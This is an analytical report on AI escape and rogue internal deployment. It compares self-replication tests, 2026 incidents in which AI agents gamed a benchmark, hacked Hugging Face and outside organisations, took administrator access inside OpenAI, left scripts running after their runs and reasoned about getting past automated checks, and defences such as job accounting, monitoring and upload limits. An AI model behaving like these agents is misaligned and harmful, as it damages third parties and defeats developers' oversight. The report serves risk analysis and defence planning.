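In the newest external tests, from October 2026, Anthropic studied whether models could spread across much weaker hardware, namely poorly secured household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do many of the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic expected small models to manage it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

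The number of hijacked devices would greatly overstate how much work an AI could do with them. A model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, so if each TV box had 2 gigabytes to spare, one replica would need eight boxes. If a message between boxes took 50 milliseconds, the eight messages needed for each token would take 0.4 seconds, even if the calculations were instant. A million boxes could hold 125,000 replicas, but with one agent on each, they would together write only as much as 6,250 agents writing 50 tokens per second each. The agents on the boxes would also be much less capable than a leading model.

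Outside experts disagreed about how seriously to take the tests. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called Anthropic's post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried because a program that could improvise new ways into devices and didn't rely on a central service might be hard to contain.

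Both could be right, because a network of small models might be very difficult to remove and still do little of the work that needs a frontier model. An escaped AI might use the network mainly to gain access to better hardware. Anthropic suggests that such models might find ways to target processors in datacenters, but nobody has tested how often they would succeed.

### Comparing the tests

In the internal tests, METR started from a real company's systems and estimated how much compute a model could take. Most of the external tests gave a model a task and recorded whether it succeeded, so they provide success rates but not an upper limit on the compute a model could obtain.

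| Test | What the model had at the start | Largest amount of compute | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | An employee's access | About one replica (estimated) | Days to weeks (estimated) |
| $5,000 test | Money and internet access | Not measured; no earnings | 4 days |
| Palisade's chain of copies | Instructions and vulnerable machines with accelerators | 4 accelerators | 2 hours 41 minutes |
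| RepliBench | Separate, simplified tasks | Not measured | Varies by task |

Current models seem better at getting compute than at keeping it, both inside the developer's datacenter and outside it. METR expected a developer to find a small internal deployment within weeks, and the models AISI tested did worst at persisting on new hardware. If both kinds of deployment ended after two weeks, an escaped model would lose the advantage of lasting longer, which might otherwise let it overtake a larger internal deployment.

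To measure directly how large a workforce of copies an agent could run, researchers would have to let it acquire compute for months and record how many accelerators it controlled each day. They could do this safely with simulated compute providers and a closed network, but the result would depend heavily on how realistically they modelled prices, identity checks and the people trying to shut the agent down.

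The existing results may already understate what models can do. Opus went from 6% to 81% on Palisade's task in three releases over nine months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that public models were quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. METR's estimate of one replica is for models from the previous winter, and the agents that companies now use may be better at keeping the compute they take.

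## Incidents in 2026 and whose compute the agents used

About four months after METR's assessment period ended, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages without authorisation, and about 700 of them joined the attack. No test had produced an unauthorised workforce close to that size. The agents ran on compute that OpenAI's researchers had assigned to them, and didn't take any accelerators to build that workforce.

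Most of the detail comes from two reports published on August 26. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and transcripts. Greenblatt is the researcher who ranked rogue internal deployment above self-exfiltration.

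### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 7, OpenAI's researchers began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a program through one specified flaw. They gave each agent a budget of reasoning tokens, and many agents ran for days. They had switched off the usual cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with safeguards on.

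Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. On July 8, one began leaving messages in a software store that many agents shared, and others soon replied. OpenAI also found that agents with more reasoning tokens were more likely to take part, so the large token budgets it set contributed to the problem.

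The number of agents involved grew because running agents abandoned their assigned work to join the attack. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted. OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11, and many of those joined too. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, over 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly. Adding agents this way didn't require renting or stealing hardware, since each recruit already had accelerator time that the developer had approved. The 1,200 agents were at most 6% of those OpenAI had launched, so there were many more to recruit.

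OpenAI redacted the agents' budgets, so any figure for their compute is an estimate. If the models took about as much compute to run as Kimi K2.6, 1,200 agents running at once would occupy 300 GB200-class chips at 4 agents per chip, or 24 chips at 50 per chip. Even 300 chips would be about 0.04% of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

The first estimate can be roughly checked against the length of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues describe most of them as very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was 5 million, the 1,200 agents produced 6 billion tokens. At Epoch AI's rates for longer inputs, that would take between 8 and 93 chips running for five days. This is lower than the first estimate partly because the agents didn't all run at the same time. By either estimate, the attack needed very little of OpenAI's hardware. METR's winter estimate of one replica per rogue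 deployment works out to 3 to 27 such chips, so the agents may well have used more compute than METR thought an agent could take at Anthropic.

The agents could have done at most about 6,000 days of work between the evening of July 8 and the end of July 13, counting each agent as one worker. A single replica with 256 instances would do nearly as much in three weeks. Much of the agents' work was wasted. They worked out within hours how to generate the correct answers, but wrongly believed that OpenAI would check how they had obtained them. They spent days trying to fool that check, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about it.

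The agents did much better at the attack itself. They went from running code on a single Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, but they found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped. The researchers had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Their count of 700 attackers comes from a search by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they expect its analysis contains errors they didn't catch.

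### Why the attack faded

At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think an outside process probably killed the runs, because the agents hadn't been discussing so many budgets running out at the same time. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because so many agents had stopped and partly because the agents had found little that helped them cheat. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

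OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until July 20. Most of the attack had ended eight days earlier. If the investigators are right about the cause, it ended because something stopped processes on OpenAI's own systems, without anyone intending to stop an attack. Such an accident would not have stopped an escaped model running on rented accelerators.

But an agent's project could continue after its run ended. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, which then assigned work that involved hundreds of others. A rogue project inside a developer could therefore outlast any single allocation of compute, as long as the developer keeps launching agents that can find the notes.

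### Running code is different from running a model

The agents executed code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. A small program on those servers fetched commands, carried them out and returned the results, while the model that chose the commands ran on OpenAI's accelerators. Because the 41 servers did no inference, they gave the existing agents more machines to act on but didn't increase the number of agents, so they don't count as accelerators in the workforce formula.

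The agents could have created more agents outside OpenAI only if they had model weights and enough accelerators to hold them. OpenAI doesn't report that they copied any weights. The largest file the report mentions them taking was 731 megabytes. A trillion-weight model stored at half a byte per weight takes up 500 gigabytes, nearly 700 times as much.

The agents also took control of a customer's container, an isolated software environment, on Modal, a cloud service that rents out computing. Such access would be useful to an escaped model. The agents used the container to reach the internet, run scripts and pass data to and from Hugging Face. Modal says its own platform remained secure.

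Some agents set up scripts that would send information to the message board after the agents' runs had finished. If a developer cuts off an agent's accelerators, the agent can't make new decisions, but any programs it left elsewhere may keep running until somebody removes them.

The same distinction applies to the incidents Anthropic disclosed on July 30. Its Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and one of the models, Mythos 5, wrote a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. Those systems ran only the package, so they shouldn't be counted as 15 copies of the model, although the package could do harm on each of them.

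### Accelerators diverted to mining

The clearest report of an AI diverting accelerators from their assigned purpose comes from the Alibaba-affiliated researchers who built ROME, an agent model. They reported that an agent in training had used some of their GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, agents misused accelerator time that was already available to them.

Mining doesn't add agents to a workforce either, but it could turn a developer's compute into money that an escaped model could spend. It would probably earn much less than the compute was worth. Parks, the cloud fraudster, mined less than 30 cents of cryptocurrency for each dollar of computing he stole. At that ratio, mining on 100 diverted accelerators would earn enough to rent fewer than 30. This is only a rough guide, because cryptocurrency prices have changed a great deal since 2021. The agent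 also couldn't use the money unless it controlled the account that received it.

### Administrator access inside OpenAI

The events closest to a rogue internal deployment with escalated permissions happened after the attack on Hugging Face. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster in OpenAI's research environment. Some were instances of a second internal model, which used keys that agents from the earlier incident had left behind. In response, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and shut down six pods, the units in which the cluster runs software.

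With that access, an agent could change parts of the system it was never supposed to touch. OpenAI doesn't report that any of the six pods ran a model. To run more instances of itself there, an agent would still have needed accelerators and its own weights. So the agents had gained a great deal of access without adding instances of themselves, whereas the AI in Greenblatt's worst case has both the access and the extra instances.

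OpenAI was slow to act on the warnings it had. Agents first gained administrator access to the shared software store on June 26. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity the next day, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. The agents' heavy traffic crashed the store on July 4, and OpenAI took it offline the next day. The second round of activity ran from July 8 to July 20. The two periods lasted 9 and 12 days, which fits David Rein's estimate of days to weeks.

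Those periods might have been much longer if the agents had tried to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but very rarely about avoiding detection by people. The agents crashed a system that OpenAI's staff needed and posted tens of thousands of messages on it. A model trying to keep a deployment running for months would have good reason to avoid both.

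Shutting everything down also took time. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on July 20, and by July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the research model's family. They later found another version still handling a little traffic and stopped it on July 29. That version wasn't a secret deployment, so an unauthorised one might have taken longer to find. As Redwood Research points out, a developer knows where its datacenter is, but it also has to know which jobs to stop, unless it is willing to stop them all.

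### What had not happened by October

The table compares the incidents by who supplied the compute for the model and what the agents gained.

| Incident | Compute that ran the model | What the agents gained |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI's, assigned to an evaluation | Administrator-level access and code running on 41 of its servers |
| OpenAI's own cluster, July 19 | OpenAI's, assigned to evaluations | Administrator access and six pods |
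| Anthropic's evaluations | Compute assigned to the evaluations | Access to three organisations and code running on 15 outside systems |
| ROME | The developer's, assigned to training | Accelerator time, which the agent used for mining |

None of these cases was a full escape, and only a full escape would free a model from its developer's hardware. Sourbut's October 2026 typology still classes full escape as hypothetical, and Transformer likewise treats a model copying itself to an outside server as a possible later step.

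Lack of opportunity may not fully explain why the Hugging Face attackers didn't go further. In one transcript, an agent noted that it had credentials for a cloud computing service and that nothing on the message board forbade using them. Yet the agents' recorded reasoning gives little sign that they wanted compute for its own sake. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in how the benchmark would score them and 66 in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. The agents mostly used what they obtained to keep working on the benchmark, which makes the second number less worrying.

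Some agents, including one with a very large budget left, also agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results might help others. An agent whose main aim was to keep running would probably have refused. Their agreement is weaker evidence about the group's aims, since agents that cared about a shared project might give up their own runs and still try to keep the project supplied with compute.

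One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". OpenAI stresses that the conditions were unusual, with impossible tasks, very long runs and no production safeguards. In its preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. But research systems often run without those protections, and they have access to much of a developer's compute.

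The public record is also incomplete, because it depends mostly on what developers choose to disclose. Transformer describes another internal OpenAI model that broke through its restrictions and published benchmark results that OpenAI had told it to keep private. OpenAI disclosed that case at least ten weeks after it happened. Transformer quotes Mackenzie Arnold's view that even the Hugging Face attack seemingly wouldn't have qualified for mandatory reporting under the AI safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. If an agent took a few dozen of its developer's accelerators and harmed nobody outside the company, the public might never hear about it, even if the developer found out.

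## What the difference means for which defences come first

None of the incidents of 2026 came close to the worst case of either threat, so a developer has little experience to guide how it divides security staff between the two. Greenblatt ranks the priorities in an essay for Redwood Research. He would first prevent or catch rogue internal deployments, in which an AI could have the most compute and perhaps escalated permissions. Second, he would ensure the company can get useful, unsabotaged work from AIs that may be misaligned. Third, he would prevent self-exfiltration and other security failures.

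Greenblatt ranks useful work above preventing an escape because he hopes the company will reach safety by using its AIs for safety research. They would do this research until the company can hand over to AIs that are somewhat more capable than people and that it has reason to trust. If the AIs sabotage the research, the company might hand over to a misaligned successor. Greenblatt would start with research that people can check easily. He ranks security work slightly lower because he thinks it is less limited by a shortage of labour.

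### How the order depends on willingness to pause

The ranking assumes a developer that is willing and able to pause for about six months to reduce the risk from misalignment. If the developer is less willing, Greenblatt puts useful work first, since preventing rogue internal deployments might be infeasible. If the world is much more willing, so that a pause of over five years seems likely unless AIs prevent it, he might move self-exfiltration to second, but rogue internal deployment stays first. Self-exfiltration isn't first in any of these cases.

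The later essay *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures by political will. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months, and in Plan D a small team inside the company works with limited compute. Six months falls within Plan C, but a pause of more than five years would need something like Plan A.

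OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were much shorter than six months. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause after the September incident lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI might pause for longer if it caught a model scheming, but these pauses suggest it is closer to Greenblatt's less willing developer than to the one he assumes.

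That doesn't mean it should give up on preventing internal deployments. A company may refuse to stop training for six months but still pay for monitoring and make its researchers register their jobs, as OpenAI has done since July. Greenblatt's low-will case fits a company that won't do those things either. *Ten people on the inside* describes such a company, where about ten staff work on misalignment with a minimal budget, and argues that they could still reduce the risk substantially. Ten people could hardly make every research team account for its accelerators, but they could check some of the safety research that AIs produce, which is consistent with Greenblatt putting useful work first.

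### Why an escape matters more if the world plans to stop

A developer can't take back a file that is already on someone else's computer, and a long pause in development would remove the protection that newer models and better-equipped rivals provide. If an escaped model started with 64 accelerators and doubled its hardware every year, it would have about 2,000 after five years.

Governments would then have to choose between keeping the pause while the escaped model caught up and ending it to build stronger defences. A country that merely suspected an escape might use that suspicion as a reason to leave the agreement. The escaped model could therefore make a pause unworkable even with less compute than a large internal deployment.

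A pause would make a rogue internal deployment easier to deal with. There would be fewer approved jobs for it to hide among, and the developer could switch off idle accelerators without losing any work. A pause would help less if the company stopped training but kept serving customers, because its inference servers would still be busy.

An international pause might make it harder for an escaped model to get hardware, which a pause by a single company would not. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal by AI Futures Project in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips and locate all existing ones. An escaped model couldn't easily buy thousands of chips under that agreement, though it might hijack known ones or find a country that had hidden some.

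### Probability, harm and effort

Compute affects how much harm a deployment could do, but a developer also needs to know how likely the deployment is. Multiplying harm by likelihood gives a rough score. In the table, a harm of 1 is the harm from an escape while companies keep developing better models. All the numbers are invented to show the method.

| Threat | Probability | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
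| Severe rogue internal deployment | 1% | 10 | 0.10 |
| Escape, with no pause planned | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Escape that also rules out a planned pause | 5% | 3 | 0.15 |

Defences against an internal deployment come first if nobody plans to pause, even though an escape is five times as likely. If an escape would also rule out a pause, defences against escape come first. The order changes when the harm from an escape exceeds 2.

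Measuring harm by compute would give a very different result. An internal deployment using a quarter of a 500,000-accelerator site has about 2,000 times as many instances as an escaped model with 64 accelerators. If harm rose in proportion, the internal case would rank first even at a probability of 0.003%. A harm of 10 assumes that extra instances add much less harm than that. One reason to assume this is that a single escaped replica might be enough to spoil a pause.

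The table also leaves out small internal deployments, which METR already considered plausible in early 2026. If a small deployment had a 20% probability and a harm of 0.1, it would add only 0.02 to the internal score.

But a small internal deployment might also lead to an escape, because an unmonitored agent near the weights would have time to look for a way to send them out. If half of all escapes began this way and a pause were planned, preventing internal deployments of every size would remove 0.10 for the severe case, 0.02 for the small ones and 0.075 for the escapes they led to. That total of 0.195 is more than the 0.15 from preventing every escape, so preventing internal deployments would again come first.

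These scores measure how much risk there is, but a developer also needs to know how much risk each unit of effort removes. Suppose a unit is ten engineers working for a year, and that it can cut either the remaining risk of a severe internal deployment by a fifth or the remaining risk of an escape by half. To keep the arithmetic simple, the next table treats the two risks as separate.

| | Risk removed by a unit spent on internal deployment | By the first unit spent on escape | By the second | By the third |
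|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause planned | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Pause planned | 0.020 | 0.075 | 0.038 | 0.019 |

If no pause is planned, the developer should put its first unit into preventing escape, even though escape has the lower score, and its second into internal deployment. If a pause is planned, it should put the first two units into preventing escape and the third into internal deployment. In both cases, it should work on both threats well before it has finished with either.

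Greenblatt's advice for less willing developers follows the same logic. If a unit of effort could cut the internal risk by only 2%, that would lower the risk by 0.002 in absolute terms, and almost any other work would be a better use of the engineers' time. The internal deployment would be as harmful as before, but the developer could do little about it.

### Matching defences to threats

Some defences work against only one of the threats, while others help with both.

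| Defence | Effect on a rogue internal deployment | Effect on an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for accelerator use | Reveals work that nobody approved | None on rented hardware; a cloud company could use it to find hijacked accelerators |
| Approval by several people for access to weights | Makes it harder for an agent to load its own weights | Makes it harder for an agent to copy them |
| Upload limits and other barriers around the weights | Little, unless they also keep agents away from the weights | The main barrier |
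| Customer checks by compute providers | None | Make it harder to rent accelerators after an escape |
| Monitoring of agents | Can catch the preparations or the deployment itself | Can catch the preparations, but may be too slow to stop the copying |

Requiring several people to approve opening the weights file would help against both threats. If it cut each risk by a tenth with no pause planned, it would lower the internal score by 0.010 and the escape score by 0.005. But an agent that can send requests to a server with the weights already loaded can use the model without opening the file, so it needs no approval. An agent with administrator access might also be able to grant the approvals itself, unless it can't reach the system that records them.

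Weight security can cover both threats if developers define it broadly. *What's the short timeline plan?* uses the term to include preventing exfiltration and preventing a malicious actor from doing large fine-tuning runs inside the company. It also includes protecting research secrets, which would help rivals train a similar model without stealing the weights, but notes that this probably requires different measures.

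OpenAI's new Control Room shows how a developer might account for its models' work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job gets an ID, which it must send to the inference engine with every request for model output. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to run. If a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room rejects the request. All requests are also rejected if Control Room fails, so an agent can't get unrestricted access by crashing it.

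This would catch a job that tried to use the engine without permission, but not Shlegeris's twenty-line program, which loads the weights itself and never contacts the engine. OpenAI also constantly checks whether anyone is running models outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Comparing all accelerator hours with the approved jobs would be a useful second check, particularly if different people kept the two sets of records.

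### An hour inside the datacenter and an hour outside it

In *Control Room*, OpenAI promises to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Reaching that decision takes longer. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, if staff couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the work.

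At that speed, an internal deployment would last about an hour. Even with 500,000 instances, it could do only about 21,000 days of work, compared with 15 million if it ran for 30 days. An escaped model with 256 instances would match those 21,000 days in less than three months without adding any more. Monitoring that worked this well would remove most of the internal deployment's compute advantage, so a developer that had it should probably focus more on preventing escape next. But an agent with escalated permissions could still do a lot of damage in an hour.

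OpenAI has some evidence that its monitoring can be this fast. In a simulation of the July attack, the new system could have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their restricted environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In September, when another model found a way onto the internet, the real system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later.

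We can't learn much from either case about a model that is trying to hide from people, which the July agents rarely did. Even a fast monitor also helps only if it is running. OpenAI left the model that broke into Hugging Face unmonitored because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

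An hour may also be too long to stop an escape. At one gigabyte per second, copying out a trillion-weight model (500 gigabytes) would take about eight minutes, and a ten-trillion-weight model (5 terabytes) would take 83 minutes. If the developer capped uploads at 10 megabytes per second, the smaller model would take 14 hours and the larger one nearly six days, which would give the monitor more time to detect the copying. The developer can end an internal deployment even if it acts late, but stopping an agent that has already copied out its weights leaves the copy running.

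Greenblatt makes a related distinction between harms that take a few actions and harms that take many. An AI might start a rogue deployment with only a few actions, so he thinks companies should sometimes block suspicious actions until someone reviews them. Most sabotage would take many actions, so slower review afterwards could be enough. A reader commented on his essay that some harms need few actions but still leave time for review. An AI could quickly produce training data that would misalign the next model, but the company could catch this at any time before training on the data.

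Monitoring takes compute as well as staff. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, but The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't give the absolute amount. If the monitored work used a tenth of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, monitoring it would take about another 35,000. A rogue deployment with 5,000 accelerators would divert far less compute than that, so the reason to monitor is the harm such a deployment could do.

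Customer checks cost the developer nothing, but it can't introduce them on its own. They also do little against an escaped model that steals its compute or finds a government to host it. But they work whichever company lost the weights, which matters because a developer that protects its own models perfectly can still face one that escaped from a careless competitor. Governments therefore have more reason to push for customer checks than any single developer does.

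### What companies and laws required by late 2026

OpenAI changed its rules for internal use the most after the July attack. By November, it monitored all internal deployments that use tools and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It also trained its frontier models without live internet access. Every research job that runs a model as an agent needs an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is acceptably safe.

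These rules broadly match Greenblatt's ranking, since most of them concern models running inside the company. But OpenAI introduced them after its own agents gained administrator access, so the match doesn't show that OpenAI compared the two threats and reached the same conclusion. Cutting off internet access also does more to prevent an escape than to prevent an internal deployment, which could keep using the datacenter's accelerators.

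Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before it deployed Mythos Preview more widely as an agent inside the company. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience with a model for long-running tasks. Limited internal use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access until it had added more monitoring. Both cases suggest that developers still need to supervise a model during internal use after they have approved it.

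The companies' published safety frameworks are more general. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that Anthropic's framework has a threshold for models with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and that Google DeepMind's gives examples of safeguards for internal deployments where a model might undermine human control. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards that are robust to both misaligned models and malicious people. In August, OpenAI said it would revise its framework to cover training and deployment together.

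California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law covers the security of unreleased weights too. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Developers have to follow the plans they publish, but neither law sets a minimum standard for those plans.

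The second round of OpenAI's July incident lasted 12 days, so a deployment could begin and end in the three months between two reports. *Risk Reporting* recommends that a developer update its safety case within 14 days if an incident or a more capable model undermines it. Such an update would help regulators learn what had happened, but only the developer's own monitoring could stop a deployment in time.

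The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to protect against insider threats, explicitly including models that exfiltrate themselves or carry out sabotage. They must also describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office and tell it how they use a model to develop or oversee other models. The code binds only its signatories, and the EU's AI Act doesn't specify whether its own duties extend to internal use.

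None of these rules ranks the two threats or requires a developer to show that somebody approved all the work its accelerators do. The EU code mentions self-exfiltration and sabotage together, and the American laws leave the choice of defences to the companies. A developer could therefore comply while spending almost all its effort on just one of the threats. This flexibility has some value, since the right balance depends on how well a company already monitors its models and whether a long pause is likely. But regulators can't judge a company's balance unless its reports include details such as how many accelerator hours it couldn't match to an approved job.

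Rules for organisations that use AI models have a different gap. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, find that most US government programmes against insider threats apply only to people, although agencies now run AI models on classified networks. They recommend testing whether those models misuse their access and monitoring them continuously. If an agency holds a model's weights on its own accelerators, a rogue deployment there would have some of the advantages of one inside the developer, but the developer might not be able to see it or shut it down.
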